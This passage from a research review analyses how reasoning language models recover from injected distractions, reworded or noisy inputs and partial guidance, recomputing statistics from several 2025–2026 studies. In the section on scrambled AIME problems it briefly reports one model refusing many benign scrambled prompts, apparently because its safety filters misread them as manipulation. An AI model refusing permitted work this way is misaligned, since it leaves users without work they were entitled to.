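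Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important recovery mechanism. The paraphrase results are only indirect evidence for this, because paraphrasing also changes vocabulary and sentence structure. Paraphrasing had almost no effect on EXAONE-Deep-32B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

They also tested the effect of doubt more directly, by adding the word "Wait" after the disturbance on the logic problems. At the earliest point, this raised recovery from the unrelated sentence by 20.5 percentage points, averaged over the models. For the other six changes, the gain was between 0.6 and 3.2 points. Doubt can therefore cause recovery, at least from irrelevant text, but it does not guarantee it. In 29 of the 30 failed cases from Yang and colleagues, the model expressed doubt, but about the wrong thing.

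Recovery can also make traces much longer. Inserting the unrelated sentence at any of the five points lengthened the traces of five models by 21 to 35% on average, and those of R1-Qwen-1.5B by 146%. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by 53 to 167% for seven of the nine models and by more than 600% for the other two, R1-Qwen-1.5B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Phi's traces became about five times as long even after a correct step, so most of its increase is probably unrelated to recovery. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven models by 22 to 62%, which is consistent with less checking. These changes would affect the bill of a user who pays by the token, even where accuracy hardly changes.

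### Corrupted solutions from outside the model

Aravindan and Kejriwal used a different kind of text, the first lines of a written solution to a primary-school word problem from the benchmark GSM8K. They asked 13 models, ranging from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to finish the solution. Because the solution was part of the request, the researchers did not need access to a hidden trace and could include models that are not open-weight.

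They measured each model's accuracy after a corrupted partial solution and after the correct one, using 100 problems for each of five corruptions. They define robustness as the first accuracy divided by the second. The last column shows how much this ratio rises with a tenfold increase in model size, according to a fitted line.

| Corruption | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) | Gain in robustness per tenfold size |
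|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 18.0 | 58 | 0.194 |
| Changed unit | 8.6 | 33 | 0.065 |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 | 0.026 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0.031 |
| Added irrelevant remarks | 0.4 | 6 | 0.006 |

Size helped most against wrong calculations. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%. The exact slopes are uncertain because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the closed models, putting most at between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters. But the difference between the smallest and largest models is too big to depend on these guesses.

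Two of the other results are harder to interpret. Some questions do not state the unit of the answer, so a model could lose credit for a correct value in an unexpected unit. The small effect of irrelevant remarks does not show that models can recover from a distraction, because the remarks were scattered through a correct solution, which in the printed examples already contained the final answer.

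In the wrong-calculation test, Ministral 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered 98% of the problems correctly when given a correct partial solution. When the partial solution contained an error, Sonnet scored 99% and Ministral 69%. Accuracy with correct partial solutions could not have predicted this difference in robustness, because 12 of the 13 models scored between 95% and 99%. A harder benchmark would separate the models better and might well predict which ones notice the error.

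### How the designs differ

The four studies differ in so many ways that no two of their headline results are directly comparable.

| | Li and Goyal | Yang and colleagues | Von Recum and colleagues | Aravindan and Kejriwal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | 20% of another trace | 10 to 100% of a trace, or short filler | Usually a sentence or a paragraph | A few lines of a written solution |
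| Model's own reasoning in view | None at the first cut, then 20 to 80% of the trace | None | 10 to 90% of the trace | None |
| Content | Irrelevant | Irrelevant, wrong or empty | Irrelevant, wrong or harmless | Wrong, incomplete or padded |
| Scoring | Share of correct answers | Accuracy with and without the insertion | At least five of eight answers correct | Accuracy after a corrupted and a correct start |
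| Problems | Shared subset: all models solve them eight times out of eight | All questions, solved or not | All models have solved them | 100 random problems per corruption |
| Accuracy without harmful text | 100% on the shared subset | Above 70% on average | 85 to 100% after a correct step at the 10% point | 78 to 100% |
| Compared with | Benchmark score | Size | Size | Size |

### Which differences explain the results

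Von Recum and colleagues found much more recovery than Li and Goyal, even in the five models that took both tests: R1-Qwen-1.5B, R1-Qwen-7B, R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. Averaged over all positions, these models recovered 73% of the time from Li and Goyal's distractions on the shared mathematics problems and 93% of the time from the unrelated sentence. Because the models are the same, something about the tests must account for the 20-point difference.

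The scoring rule does not explain the difference. A majority vote raises the score of a model that is right more often than not. If a model answered every problem correctly on 70% of its attempts, it would get at least five out of eight right on about 81% of the problems. But the detailed results of von Recum and colleagues appear to be averages over single attempts, since shares of 600 problems would be multiples of 1/600 and many of the printed values are not. These averages are just as close to the ceiling as the majority-vote scores.

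Easy problems don't explain the high recovery rates either, because Li and Goyal chose their shared problems even more strictly and still found much lower recovery. The choice of problems does help explain the trend with size in von Recum and colleagues' results, because the smallest model was already less reliable on the chosen problems. Most of the larger models also score between 97 and 100% after a wrong step, so the test can hardly rank them.

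The content of the inserted text makes a clear difference. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, which uses the same models, problems and scoring for every change, an unrelated sentence does far more damage than a wrong step. Adding "Wait" raised average recovery from the unrelated sentence in the logic test by 20.5 points, which is further evidence of this damage, because recovery without the extra word must have averaged below 80%. EXAONE-Deep-32B alone cannot account for the gain. Even if all of its improvement came from this one disturbance, the other eight models would still have gained about 13 points on average.

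Models thus seem especially vulnerable to irrelevant text that starts a new task in all three studies that insert it into a trace. This largely reconciles the studies' results. The inverse scaling that Yang and colleagues found concerns short irrelevant thoughts, and von Recum and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size for unrelated text. Size helps most with wrong steps and wrong calculations, which a more capable model can check.

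However, models do not always recover easily from wrong content. Yang and colleagues found severe losses from incorrect thoughts, which were complete solutions with a final answer. Von Recum and colleagues inserted only a single wrong step into a correct trace, so the model still had the correct reasoning before the error to check against.

The best-supported explanation is that models recover better when their own reasoning remains in view. Yang and colleagues always removed it and found the largest losses. Li and Goyal removed it only at their first cut, where recovery was by far the lowest, and restoring the first paragraph recovered most of the loss. In von Recum and colleagues' test, at least a tenth of the trace always preceded the unrelated sentence. Moving that sentence from the 10% point to the 30% point raised R1-Qwen-14B's accuracy from 91.8% to 97.1%, and EXAONE-Deep-32B's accuracy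 rose steadily from 48.7% at the first point to 80.4% at the last. QwQ-32B was an exception, as its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 87.7% when the sentence came later.

Errors that models make on their own also tend to start early. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined traces by R1-Qwen-1.5B on competition problems. More than 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid were in the first 30% of the trace. The model then usually continued coherently from the wrong premise, much as the 70-billion-parameter model continued Yang and colleagues' irrelevant thoughts. When the researchers restarted the failed traces from the last valid step, a little over 20% reached the correct answer in at least one new attempt. This supports the view that the early part of a trace sets its direction, although some of these problems may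 have been too hard for such a small model.

Visible reasoning can explain at most part of the difference. The fifteen models Li and Goyal tested recovered only about 80% of the time even with 40 to 80% of the original trace visible, while most of the models von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from the unrelated sentence more than 90% of the time at the later points.

The evidence is mixed on whether length explains the remaining gap. A single sentence gives the model much less to follow than a fifth of a trace, and smaller models in Yang and colleagues' study recovered better from shorter irrelevant thoughts. But doubling the distraction from 20 to 40% of a trace lowered recovery by only about four points in Li and Goyal's test, and the Wikipedia paragraph did less damage on average than the much shorter unrelated sentence (90.7% against 86.2% correct at the earliest point). The form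 of the text may matter more than its length. Unlike the encyclopedia paragraph, the unrelated sentence begins like a new trace, with words such as "Okay, so I need to", which prompt the model to continue. None of the studies compared one sentence with a fifth of a trace under otherwise identical conditions.

### Size and benchmark score as predictors

Three of the studies compare recovery with model size, so even a perfect correlation would not show that benchmark scores predict recovery. Larger models often have higher benchmark scores, but not always. Models of the same size can also differ widely in recovery. After the early unrelated sentence, R1-Qwen-32B answered correctly 94.1% of the time, QwQ-32B 96.6% and EXAONE-Deep-32B 48.7%.

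For the five models that also took Li and Goyal's tests, it is possible to compare von Recum and colleagues' results with benchmark scores directly. Averaging over the five positions gives these percentages of correct answers in mathematics:

| Model | Benchmark score | After a correct step | After a wrong step | After an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 84.7 |
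| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 97.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 90.9 |

After a wrong step, the five models rank in the same order as on the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 1), which would happen by chance once in 120 times. After the unrelated sentence, the correlation is 0.4, because QwQ-32B drops from first place to fourth. QwQ scores 8.1 points lower after the unrelated sentence than after the correct step, the largest drop of the five, but no lower after the wrong step.

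This suggests that benchmark scores may predict recovery from errors much better than recovery from irrelevant text. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only five models, four of which had the same teacher, and the top three differ by about one point after a wrong step. The models also rank in nearly the same order after a correct step as on the benchmarks (0.9), so much of the agreement reflects how reliably each model solves the problems at all.

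### Explanations that remain untested

How closely the distraction resembles the real question may strongly affect recovery. Li and Goyal interrupted one mathematics problem with another, so the notation and style stayed the same. Von Recum and colleagues' unrelated sentences were about non-mathematical topics, which should make the change easier for a model to notice. An experiment could test this by inserting passages of equal length about a similar problem, a different branch of mathematics and a non-mathematical topic.

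The position of "Wait" could also matter, though nobody has compared the two positions used in these tests. Li and Goyal put "Wait. Let me think" before the distraction, where it may make the new topic look like a deliberate correction. The other two groups added a similar phrase after the distraction, where it casts doubt on what came before.

Some failures may be unfinished answers. Yang and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens for the R1 models but 16,384 for s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, and a disturbance can more than double the length of a trace. Counting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones would show how often models reach the token limit.

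Training is another possible cause, and comparisons of finished models cannot separate its effect from that of size.

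## Disturbing the question or the tool output instead of the reasoning

Testers can edit the question or the tool output even when they cannot edit a model's reasoning trace, so these studies can include the closed models that injection studies have to leave out, and can compare more models at once. In most of them, the models that score highest on the undisturbed benchmark also score highest under disturbance. It is harder to predict from a model's benchmark score how much its performance will drop, and the result depends heavily on how the drop is measured. The rank correlations below were calculated for this report from the papers' printed scores, unless the text attributes them to a paper.

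### What testers change

There are five common kinds of disturbance. Applied to the earlier problem, a rectangle with a perimeter of 30 cm that is twice as long as it is wide, they would look like this:

- Rewording: "The sides of a rectangle add up to 30 cm, and its length is double its width."
- Changed numbers: the perimeter becomes 36 cm, so the correct area changes from 50 to 72.
- Irrelevant facts: the question adds that someone cut the rectangle from a sheet of 20 by 30 cm.
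- Scrambled format: the words appear in reverse order, with an instruction to restore them first.
- Noisy tool results: the model has to look up the perimeter, and the tool returns an error message or half a record.

Changing the numbers in a question creates a new problem, which may be harder to calculate. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this method because a wrong answer could then come from either bad arithmetic or bad reasoning.

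### Four measures of the damage

The absolute drop is the clean score minus the disturbed score, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the clean score. The flip rate is the share of problems on which the result changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On 100 problems, a drop of 10 points can mean that the model failed 10 it had solved before, or that it failed 25 it had solved and solved 15 it had failed. Some flips happen without any disturbance. If a model solves a problem on half its attempts, its result will differ between two identical runs half the time.

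The fourth measure, effective robustness, comes from research on image classifiers around 2020. When researchers tested many classifiers on new photographs, nearly all did worse than on the original test, but their new scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against their old ones. The researchers therefore asked how far a model lay above or below that line:

effective robustness = disturbed score − (a + b · clean score)

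Here a and b describe the line fitted to all the models.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same two models. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models as agents that talk to simulated users and call tools. The table compares two of the models on τ²-bench, one of its tests, with and without corrupted tool output. The fitted line, 0.90 times the clean score minus 15.6, is this report's own calculation from all 25 model settings in the paper.

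| | Qwen3-Max, thinking | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Which looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 87% | 53% | |
| Score with tool noise | 56% | 28% | |
| Absolute drop | 31 points | 25 points | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Relative drop | 36% | 47% | Qwen3-Max |
| Distance from the line | −7 points | −4 points | GPT-3.5 Turbo |

Qwen3-Max completes twice as many tasks as GPT-3.5 Turbo under noise, yet two of the three measures rate Qwen3-Max as less robust. The absolute drop favours weak models because they have fewer points to lose. Effective robustness includes only the part of robustness that the clean score doesn't predict. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the distances from it have exactly zero correlation with the clean score across the fitted models, so the measure can't be used to test whether benchmark scores predict robustness.

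### Agents with noisy users and tools

Wang and colleagues took their types of noise from logs of real conversations. Users contradicted themselves, drifted off topic or added irrelevant detail, and tools failed, left out data or returned false information. A language model then wrote the noise, using instructions that the researchers had tuned to reduce a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. All tested models received noise written from the same instructions, and each attempted every task four times.

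The table shows the rank correlation between clean and noisy scores for the 25 settings, and the average share of their clean scores that models kept. "Search" is a set of questions that require looking up several facts.

| Test and noise | Rank correlation | Share kept, thinking off | Share kept, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tool noise | 0.89 | 62% | 69% |
| τ²-bench, user noise | 0.96 | 87% | 90% |
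| VitaBench, tool noise | 0.92 | 74% | 79% |
| VitaBench, user noise | 0.96 | 79% | 83% |
| Search, tool noise | 0.94 | 82% | 78% |

The models stay in much the same order in every test, but their clean scores predict the size of the loss less well. On τ²-bench with tool noise, the clean score has a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the number of points lost and 0.51 with the share of the score kept. The 25 settings include several models twice, with thinking on and off, so they are not fully independent.

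Wang and colleagues conclude that thinking models are less robust than non-thinking ones in most scenarios, because they treat the noise as meaningful and build an argument around it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main table, where the thinking models kept a larger share of their score in four of the five comparisons. Of the eight models listed in both modes, six kept more of their τ²-bench score under tool noise with thinking on. Wang and colleagues base their conclusion on a breakdown by scenario, which may weight the results differently, but the averages are not evidence that reasoning makes agents more fragile.

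Tool noise did more damage than user noise, at least on τ²-bench. A model can often guess what a confused user meant, but not what a failed database query would have returned. Noise in the middle of a task hurt most models more than noise at the start or the end, whereas in the injection results early distractions did the most harm. Early noise may do less damage here because an agent that has just begun a task has few findings to corrupt.

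### Rewording whole benchmarks

The most direct way to test whether a benchmark's ranking of models is robust is to reword every question and rank many models again. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) did this for 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking stayed relatively stable.

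The wide spread in the models' scores makes the stability less impressive. Average scores ranged from 87% down to 24%, about what guessing among four options would give, and six of the 34 models were at that level. Rewording would have to change scores enormously to put the best model below the worst. The five leading models scored between 83% and 87%, and a correlation over all 34 is weak evidence of whether those five kept the same ranks.

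Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, seem to have found the opposite. A single change to the questions altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. They tried 15 changes that preserve meaning, including typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and five quotation marks at each end of the question. The table shows average scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks for three of the changes. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

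| Model | Clean | Typos | Quotation marks | Changed sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 57.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 45.3 |
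| Rank correlation with clean scores | | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

By these averages, the ranking is almost as stable as in the study by Lunardi and colleagues. The 63% figure looks worse because it includes any change in the ranking, however small. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six counts as a change, but the rank correlation is still 0.94.

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the models on each benchmark separately, which makes the order less stable. They report average correlations from 0.63, when they added blank lines around the question, to 0.91, when they added spaces around punctuation. But if the scores are first averaged over all benchmarks, the blank lines do not change the order of the six models. Some of the reordering on single benchmarks is probably chance, since each model answered each version only once.

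Adding characters around a question can reverse the ranking of two models. On the primary-school problems of GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 65.1% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8%. With the added characters, Qwen fell to 20.5% and Llama only to 49.2%. Both models' scores on the unaltered questions are low for such easy problems, so they may have had trouble with the answer format as well as the mathematics.

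*Brittlebench* also includes a measure based on flips. For each question, it takes the share p of versions that the model answers correctly. The average of p(1 − p) is the variation due to wording, and dividing it by the total variation in correctness gives a brittleness score. The score was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. A model can score one half even if few of its answers are unstable, because better models have less total variation. For example, a model that is always right on 95% of the questions and right half the time on the other 5% has a brittleness score of 51%, although its accuracy is 97.5%.

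A smaller study helps to explain why some papers report large changes of rank. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models under three versions of the prompt. Individual models moved by up to ten places on one measure of text similarity. The models in the middle had nearly identical scores, so a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move one past several others. The top and bottom groups stayed apart.

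*FormInv* (2026) ranked nine models by how often paraphrasing a mathematics problem made them fail. When the paraphrase changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o never failed and Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time. When it spelled out a definition, GPT-4o failed 10.0% of the time and Sonnet 6.0%. Agreement between the rankings for any two paraphrase types ranged from 0.00 to 0.91 by Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs of models keep or reverse their order. The most extreme reversals involve sets of only 24 and 26 problems. The models were ranked by failure under paraphrasing rather than by benchmark score, but the results suggest that robustness to paraphrasing is not a single trait.

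### Red herrings in an economics exam

Unlike rewording, adding an irrelevant fact to a question gives the model new information that it can misuse. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding a passage that looks relevant but changes neither the solution nor the answer. The median length of these passages is 37 words. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without, which gave about 45,000 graded answers.

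The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average and by 27.3 points at most. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the other barely changed. Across all models, clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.00 with the number of points lost. Among the strongest models, losses ranged from 2 to 23 points.

A correlation of zero with the drop does not mean that the order changes much. If the loss D is unrelated to the clean score C, the correlation between the clean score and the disturbed score C − D is

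r = s_C / √(s_C² + s_D²)

where s_C and s_D are the standard deviations of the clean scores and the losses. If clean scores varied by 14 points and losses by 6, for example, r would be 0.92. A benchmark can therefore rank models well under disturbance without giving any information about how much each will lose. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict between papers that call scores reliable and papers that call robustness a separate trait.

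Akimitsu also concludes that reasoning "confers no protection". The last column of this table, an own calculation, puts that conclusion in a different light.

| Models | Number | Clean | With red herring | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but did not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

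The three groups lose about the same number of points, and the differences are well within chance. But the models without a reasoning mode lose nearly a third of their correct answers, while those that reason by default lose about a sixth. The conclusion that reasoning gives no protection therefore holds for points lost but not for the share of correct answers lost, the other usual measure. The difference in share doesn't prove that reasoning protects a model, because only five models have no reasoning mode and the groups differ in other ways.

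The average also includes problems that a model could not solve in the first place, so its score on them could not fall. Among the answers for which the models had also rated the difficulty, excluding model-problem pairs with a clean success rate below one half raises the loss from 12.6 to 21.4 points. The restricted figure is closer to what recoverability measures, and the difference shows how much the choice of problems affects the result here too.

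*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) found much less damage from irrelevant text. Sixteen open-weight models had to follow a chain of four if–then rules hidden among up to 128 irrelevant ones. Only some models did worse, and only when there were many irrelevant rules. The irrelevant rules used made-up names that never appeared in the chain, so a model could discard them by matching names. A red herring in an economics problem concerns the same market or household as the question, and the model has to understand the problem to see that it is irrelevant.

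In the same study, the models did far worse when a premise contradicted the chain and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". Models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length scored almost zero. But the prompt did not specify this answer for conflicting premises, so the low scores may be due to unclear instructions.

### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov and colleagues changed the format of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways. For example, they reversed words, interleaved two problems, or wrote the text in a grid that the model had to read in a zigzag. Each prompt explained how to restore the original, except in one version that only added pairs of "not", which cancel out.

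GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Several open-weight models with strong clean scores lost far more, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, at 47% on average, and the 7-billion-parameter OpenReasoning-Nemotron, at 53%. Clean AIME scores therefore did not reliably predict the size of the drop.

These drops have several causes, not all of them failures of reasoning. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters misclassified them as attempts at manipulation. Other models could not restore the text. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when every second line of the grid ran backwards, but 65% when the text ran up and down the columns. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 27,000 tokens on one of the grids, close to the 32,000 limit, and solved none of the problems.

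To remove the decoding step, the researchers also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. All five open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when it followed others, while the closed models were less affected. The distraction was the earlier problems and the model's own work on them, which resembles the text that Li and Goyal injected, so the weakness they found seems to occur even when nobody tampers with the trace.

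### Requiring every answer to be right

Some studies report how often a model is right on all versions of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. Many of the questions involve pictures, such as one about counting the mugs without steam. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four versions correctly, four times each, in only 85.8% of the families.

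Most of this gap comes from the stricter rule. The single-try score already includes all the versions, so the comparison doesn't separate clean scores from disturbed ones. If a model had a 97% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would get 16 in a row right 61% of the time (0.97^16). The actual figure is much higher because the failures cluster in certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models.

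The stricter rule still helps separate models with similar scores. The five leaders differ by about two points on a single try, but their scores for complete families range from 80.5% to 92.4%. These differences apply to a deliberately difficult set of questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one leading model had got wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to *The Wording Effect* (2026), which reports an average gap of 74.7 points between the share of problems answered correctly in every wording and the share answered correctly in at least one. Phi-4 has a standard score of 93.4% on GSM8K, but it answered only 38.2% of the problems correctly in every wording. This worst-case score falls as testers add wordings. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each wording correctly would get all 30 wordings of a problem right only 40% of the time. The study also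 found that models that scored above 60% on the original wording lost more from rewording than they gained. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that scores 93% can gain at most 7 points.

### Contamination or fragility

Public benchmark problems often end up in training data. This contamination can also cause a drop that has little to do with robustness, because a model may remember the answer to a problem it could not solve, then fail when new wording no longer triggers the memory. In that case, its score on the original problems was too high.

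Changing the numbers in a problem can expose memorization directly. If a model still answers 50 after the rectangle's perimeter is changed to 36 cm, it has probably recalled the original problem. Researchers can also compare old problems with new ones of equal difficulty. Suppose rewording lowers a model's score by 12 points on a benchmark that was public before the model was trained, and by 5 points on problems written afterwards. Fragility would then account for about 5 of the 12 points and contamination for the other 7.

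Contamination does not easily explain several of the results above. Putting quotation marks around a question leaves its wording intact, so a remembered answer should still be available, but Qwen3-8B lost 16 points. Models that restored a scrambled AIME problem also had its original wording available. Lunardi and colleagues found similar variability on benchmark questions published for training and on those reserved for testing, though this is weak evidence because both sets had been public for years.

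The economics exam is stronger evidence, because its problems are not public in their present form. Akimitsu adds that contamination cannot bias the result, since both versions share an underlying problem and any help from memory cancels out. This is true only if memory helps equally with both versions. If the added passage kept a model from recognising a familiar problem, the loss of that help would be part of the measured drop.

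Contamination can also make high scorers look fragile in a comparison, because it raises a contaminated model's clean score and its drop by the same amount. Random error has a similar effect, because a model that was lucky on the clean test will usually drop further on the next one. Both would raise the correlation between clean accuracy and the size of the drop, so it is notable that Akimitsu found no correlation.

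## Giving a model part of a stronger model's reasoning

A model that ignores irrelevant text might also ignore useful text, so a recovery test cannot show whether a model benefits from help. Li and Goyal tested this separately on ten of their fifteen models by starting each model's reasoning trace with the opening of a stronger model's solution. When the models were given the same problems, those with higher benchmark scores usually did better with this help, but even the best solved fewer than one problem in ten. Studies that used other problems and counted successes differently have found much larger benefits.

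### How the guidability test works

Li and Goyal took mathematics problems that the tested model had solved at most once in eight attempts. For each problem, they took a reasoning trace from one of three stronger models, or guides (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B). They kept the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the trace's tokens, placed them at the start of the tested model's own trace and let the model continue. The guidability score is the share of correct final answers, averaged over the four lengths.

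In the earlier rectangle problem, where the perimeter is 30 cm, the guide might write, "Call the width w. The length is 2w, so the perimeter is 6w." The model still has to work out that w is 5 cm and the area is 50 cm². The model writes nothing before the guide's text, because an early mistake could make it continue with a wrong approach.

This test excludes the five models with the highest benchmark scores because they fail too few problems. The other ten have benchmark scores between 47.5% and 72.3%. Each model's individual subset contains all the problems it almost never solves. The shared subset contains only problems that none of the ten solved more than once in eight attempts, so these problems are very hard, whereas those in the recovery test's shared subset were very easy.

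### Low scores, even with a model's own teacher

On the shared subset, guidability ranged from 3.0% for R1-Qwen-1.5B to 9.2% for R1-Qwen-32B. More guidance helped a little, but R1-Qwen-32B still solved only 14.2% of the problems when given 80% of the guide's trace. On the individual subsets, scores ranged from 19.7% to 35.0%.

The results show no advantage in giving a distilled model its own teacher's reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B scored 25.6% with Qwen3-235B, one of its teachers, compared with 31.1% with QwQ-32B and 33.4% with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was the best guide for seven of the ten models, including both OpenThinker3 models, whose teacher was QwQ-32B. This comparison is rough because the guides did not cover the same problems. For instance, R1-Qwen-1.5B received DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 168 problems and QwQ-32B's on 363.

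Li and Goyal also gave all fifteen models guidance on problems that the models always solve alone. Scores were between 98.1% and 99.7%, and Li and Goyal conclude that unfamiliar writing does not explain the low scores on hard problems. The result shows that another model's correct reasoning does little harm. But a model that can solve a problem alone doesn't need to understand the guide's text, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that models can follow unfamiliar reasoning when they need help.

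### Why the two subsets rank the models in opposite orders

The paper does not calculate how guidability relates to benchmark scores. The correlations and the last two columns of the table below are own calculations from its printed results. On the shared subset, the squared differences between the two ranks add up to 32, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 32 / (10 × 99) = 1 − 192/990 ≈ 0.81,

with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.95. R1-Llama-8B is the only large exception, since it has the second-lowest benchmark score and the fourth-highest guidability. Without it, ρ is 0.98. On the individual subsets, the squared differences add up to 268, and ρ = 1 − 1608/990 ≈ −0.62, with an interval from −0.90 to 0.01. The same ten models, with the same guides, therefore appear in nearly opposite orders.

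The reason is that the problems a strong model fails are harder than those a weak model fails. Each individual subset consists of the shared problems plus others that at least one of the ten models can solve. The paper does not give the size of the shared subset, but all 40 of its printed percentages fit a set of 345 guide traces. The shared problems therefore make up 38% of the individual subset for R1-Qwen-1.5B, which received 914 traces in total, and 72% for R1-Qwen-32B, which received 478.

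| Model | Maths score | Guidability, shared | Guidability, individual | Shared problems as part of the individual subset | Guidability on the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 3.0 | 28.4 | 38% | 44% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 8.7 | 35.0 | 45% | 57% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 3.4 | 27.1 | 43% | 45% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3 | 4.1 | 29.8 | 42% | 49% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 5.7 | 32.7 | 44% | 54% |
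| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 6.1 | 29.9 | 51% | 55% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 6.0 | 19.7 | 64% | 45% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 | 69% | 50% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 9.1 | 20.6 | 70% | 47% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 72% | 57% |

R1-Qwen-32B did better than R1-Qwen-1.5B on both the shared problems (9.2% against 3.0%) and the others (57% against 44%). Its individual score is still lower because the hardest problems make up much more of its individual subset. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, so the negative correlation on the individual subsets is not evidence that stronger models are worse at using guidance.

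Seven models were also tested on code, where the order does not reverse. The correlation is 0.54 on both subsets, with a very wide interval of −0.36 to 0.92. It comes from the gap between the four models with 1.5 billion parameters, which have low benchmark scores and solved 21 to 36% of the shared problems with guidance, and the three larger models, which solved 46 to 47%.

Using guidance also seems to be a different ability from recovering. Across the ten models, the correlation between guidability and recoverability on the shared mathematics problems is −0.18. LIMO-32B recovered least often but has the third-highest guidability.

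### When the guide has already given the answer

A guide's reasoning often contains the answer long before it ends, because reasoning models tend to check their results. If the reasoning is cut off after the guide has written that the area is 50, the model only has to copy the number. This problem, called answer leakage, inflates the guidability score.

Li and Goyal found that 18.6% of the mathematics steers on the individual subsets contained the correct answer. This share rose from about 6% for the shortest steers to 33% for the longest. Average guidability on the same subsets was 26.7%, only 8.1 points higher than the overall share of steers that contained the answer.

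The models did not always give the correct answer when the guide's steer contained it. With the longest steers, 46.2% of the steers contained the correct answer, but R1-Qwen-1.5B answered only 43.0% of the problems correctly, so it got at least 3% of the problems wrong despite being given the answer.

Such mistakes also mean that subtracting leakage from guidability gives only a minimum for the share of problems the models solved without seeing the answer. With the shortest steers, this minimum is about 9% on average and 15% for R1-Llama-8B. The models could have solved these problems by using the guide's partial reasoning, or they might have solved some of them anyway.

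The answer to a coding problem is often a program that can take many forms, so searching the steer for the answer is unreliable. The researchers instead used answer forcing. They closed the trace immediately after the steer, so that the model had to answer without further reasoning, and compared the resulting score with the score when the model could continue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each subset.

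| Model | 20% of trace, continues | 20%, forced | 80% of trace, continues | 80%, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 60.8 | 66.0 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16.9 | 16.0 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
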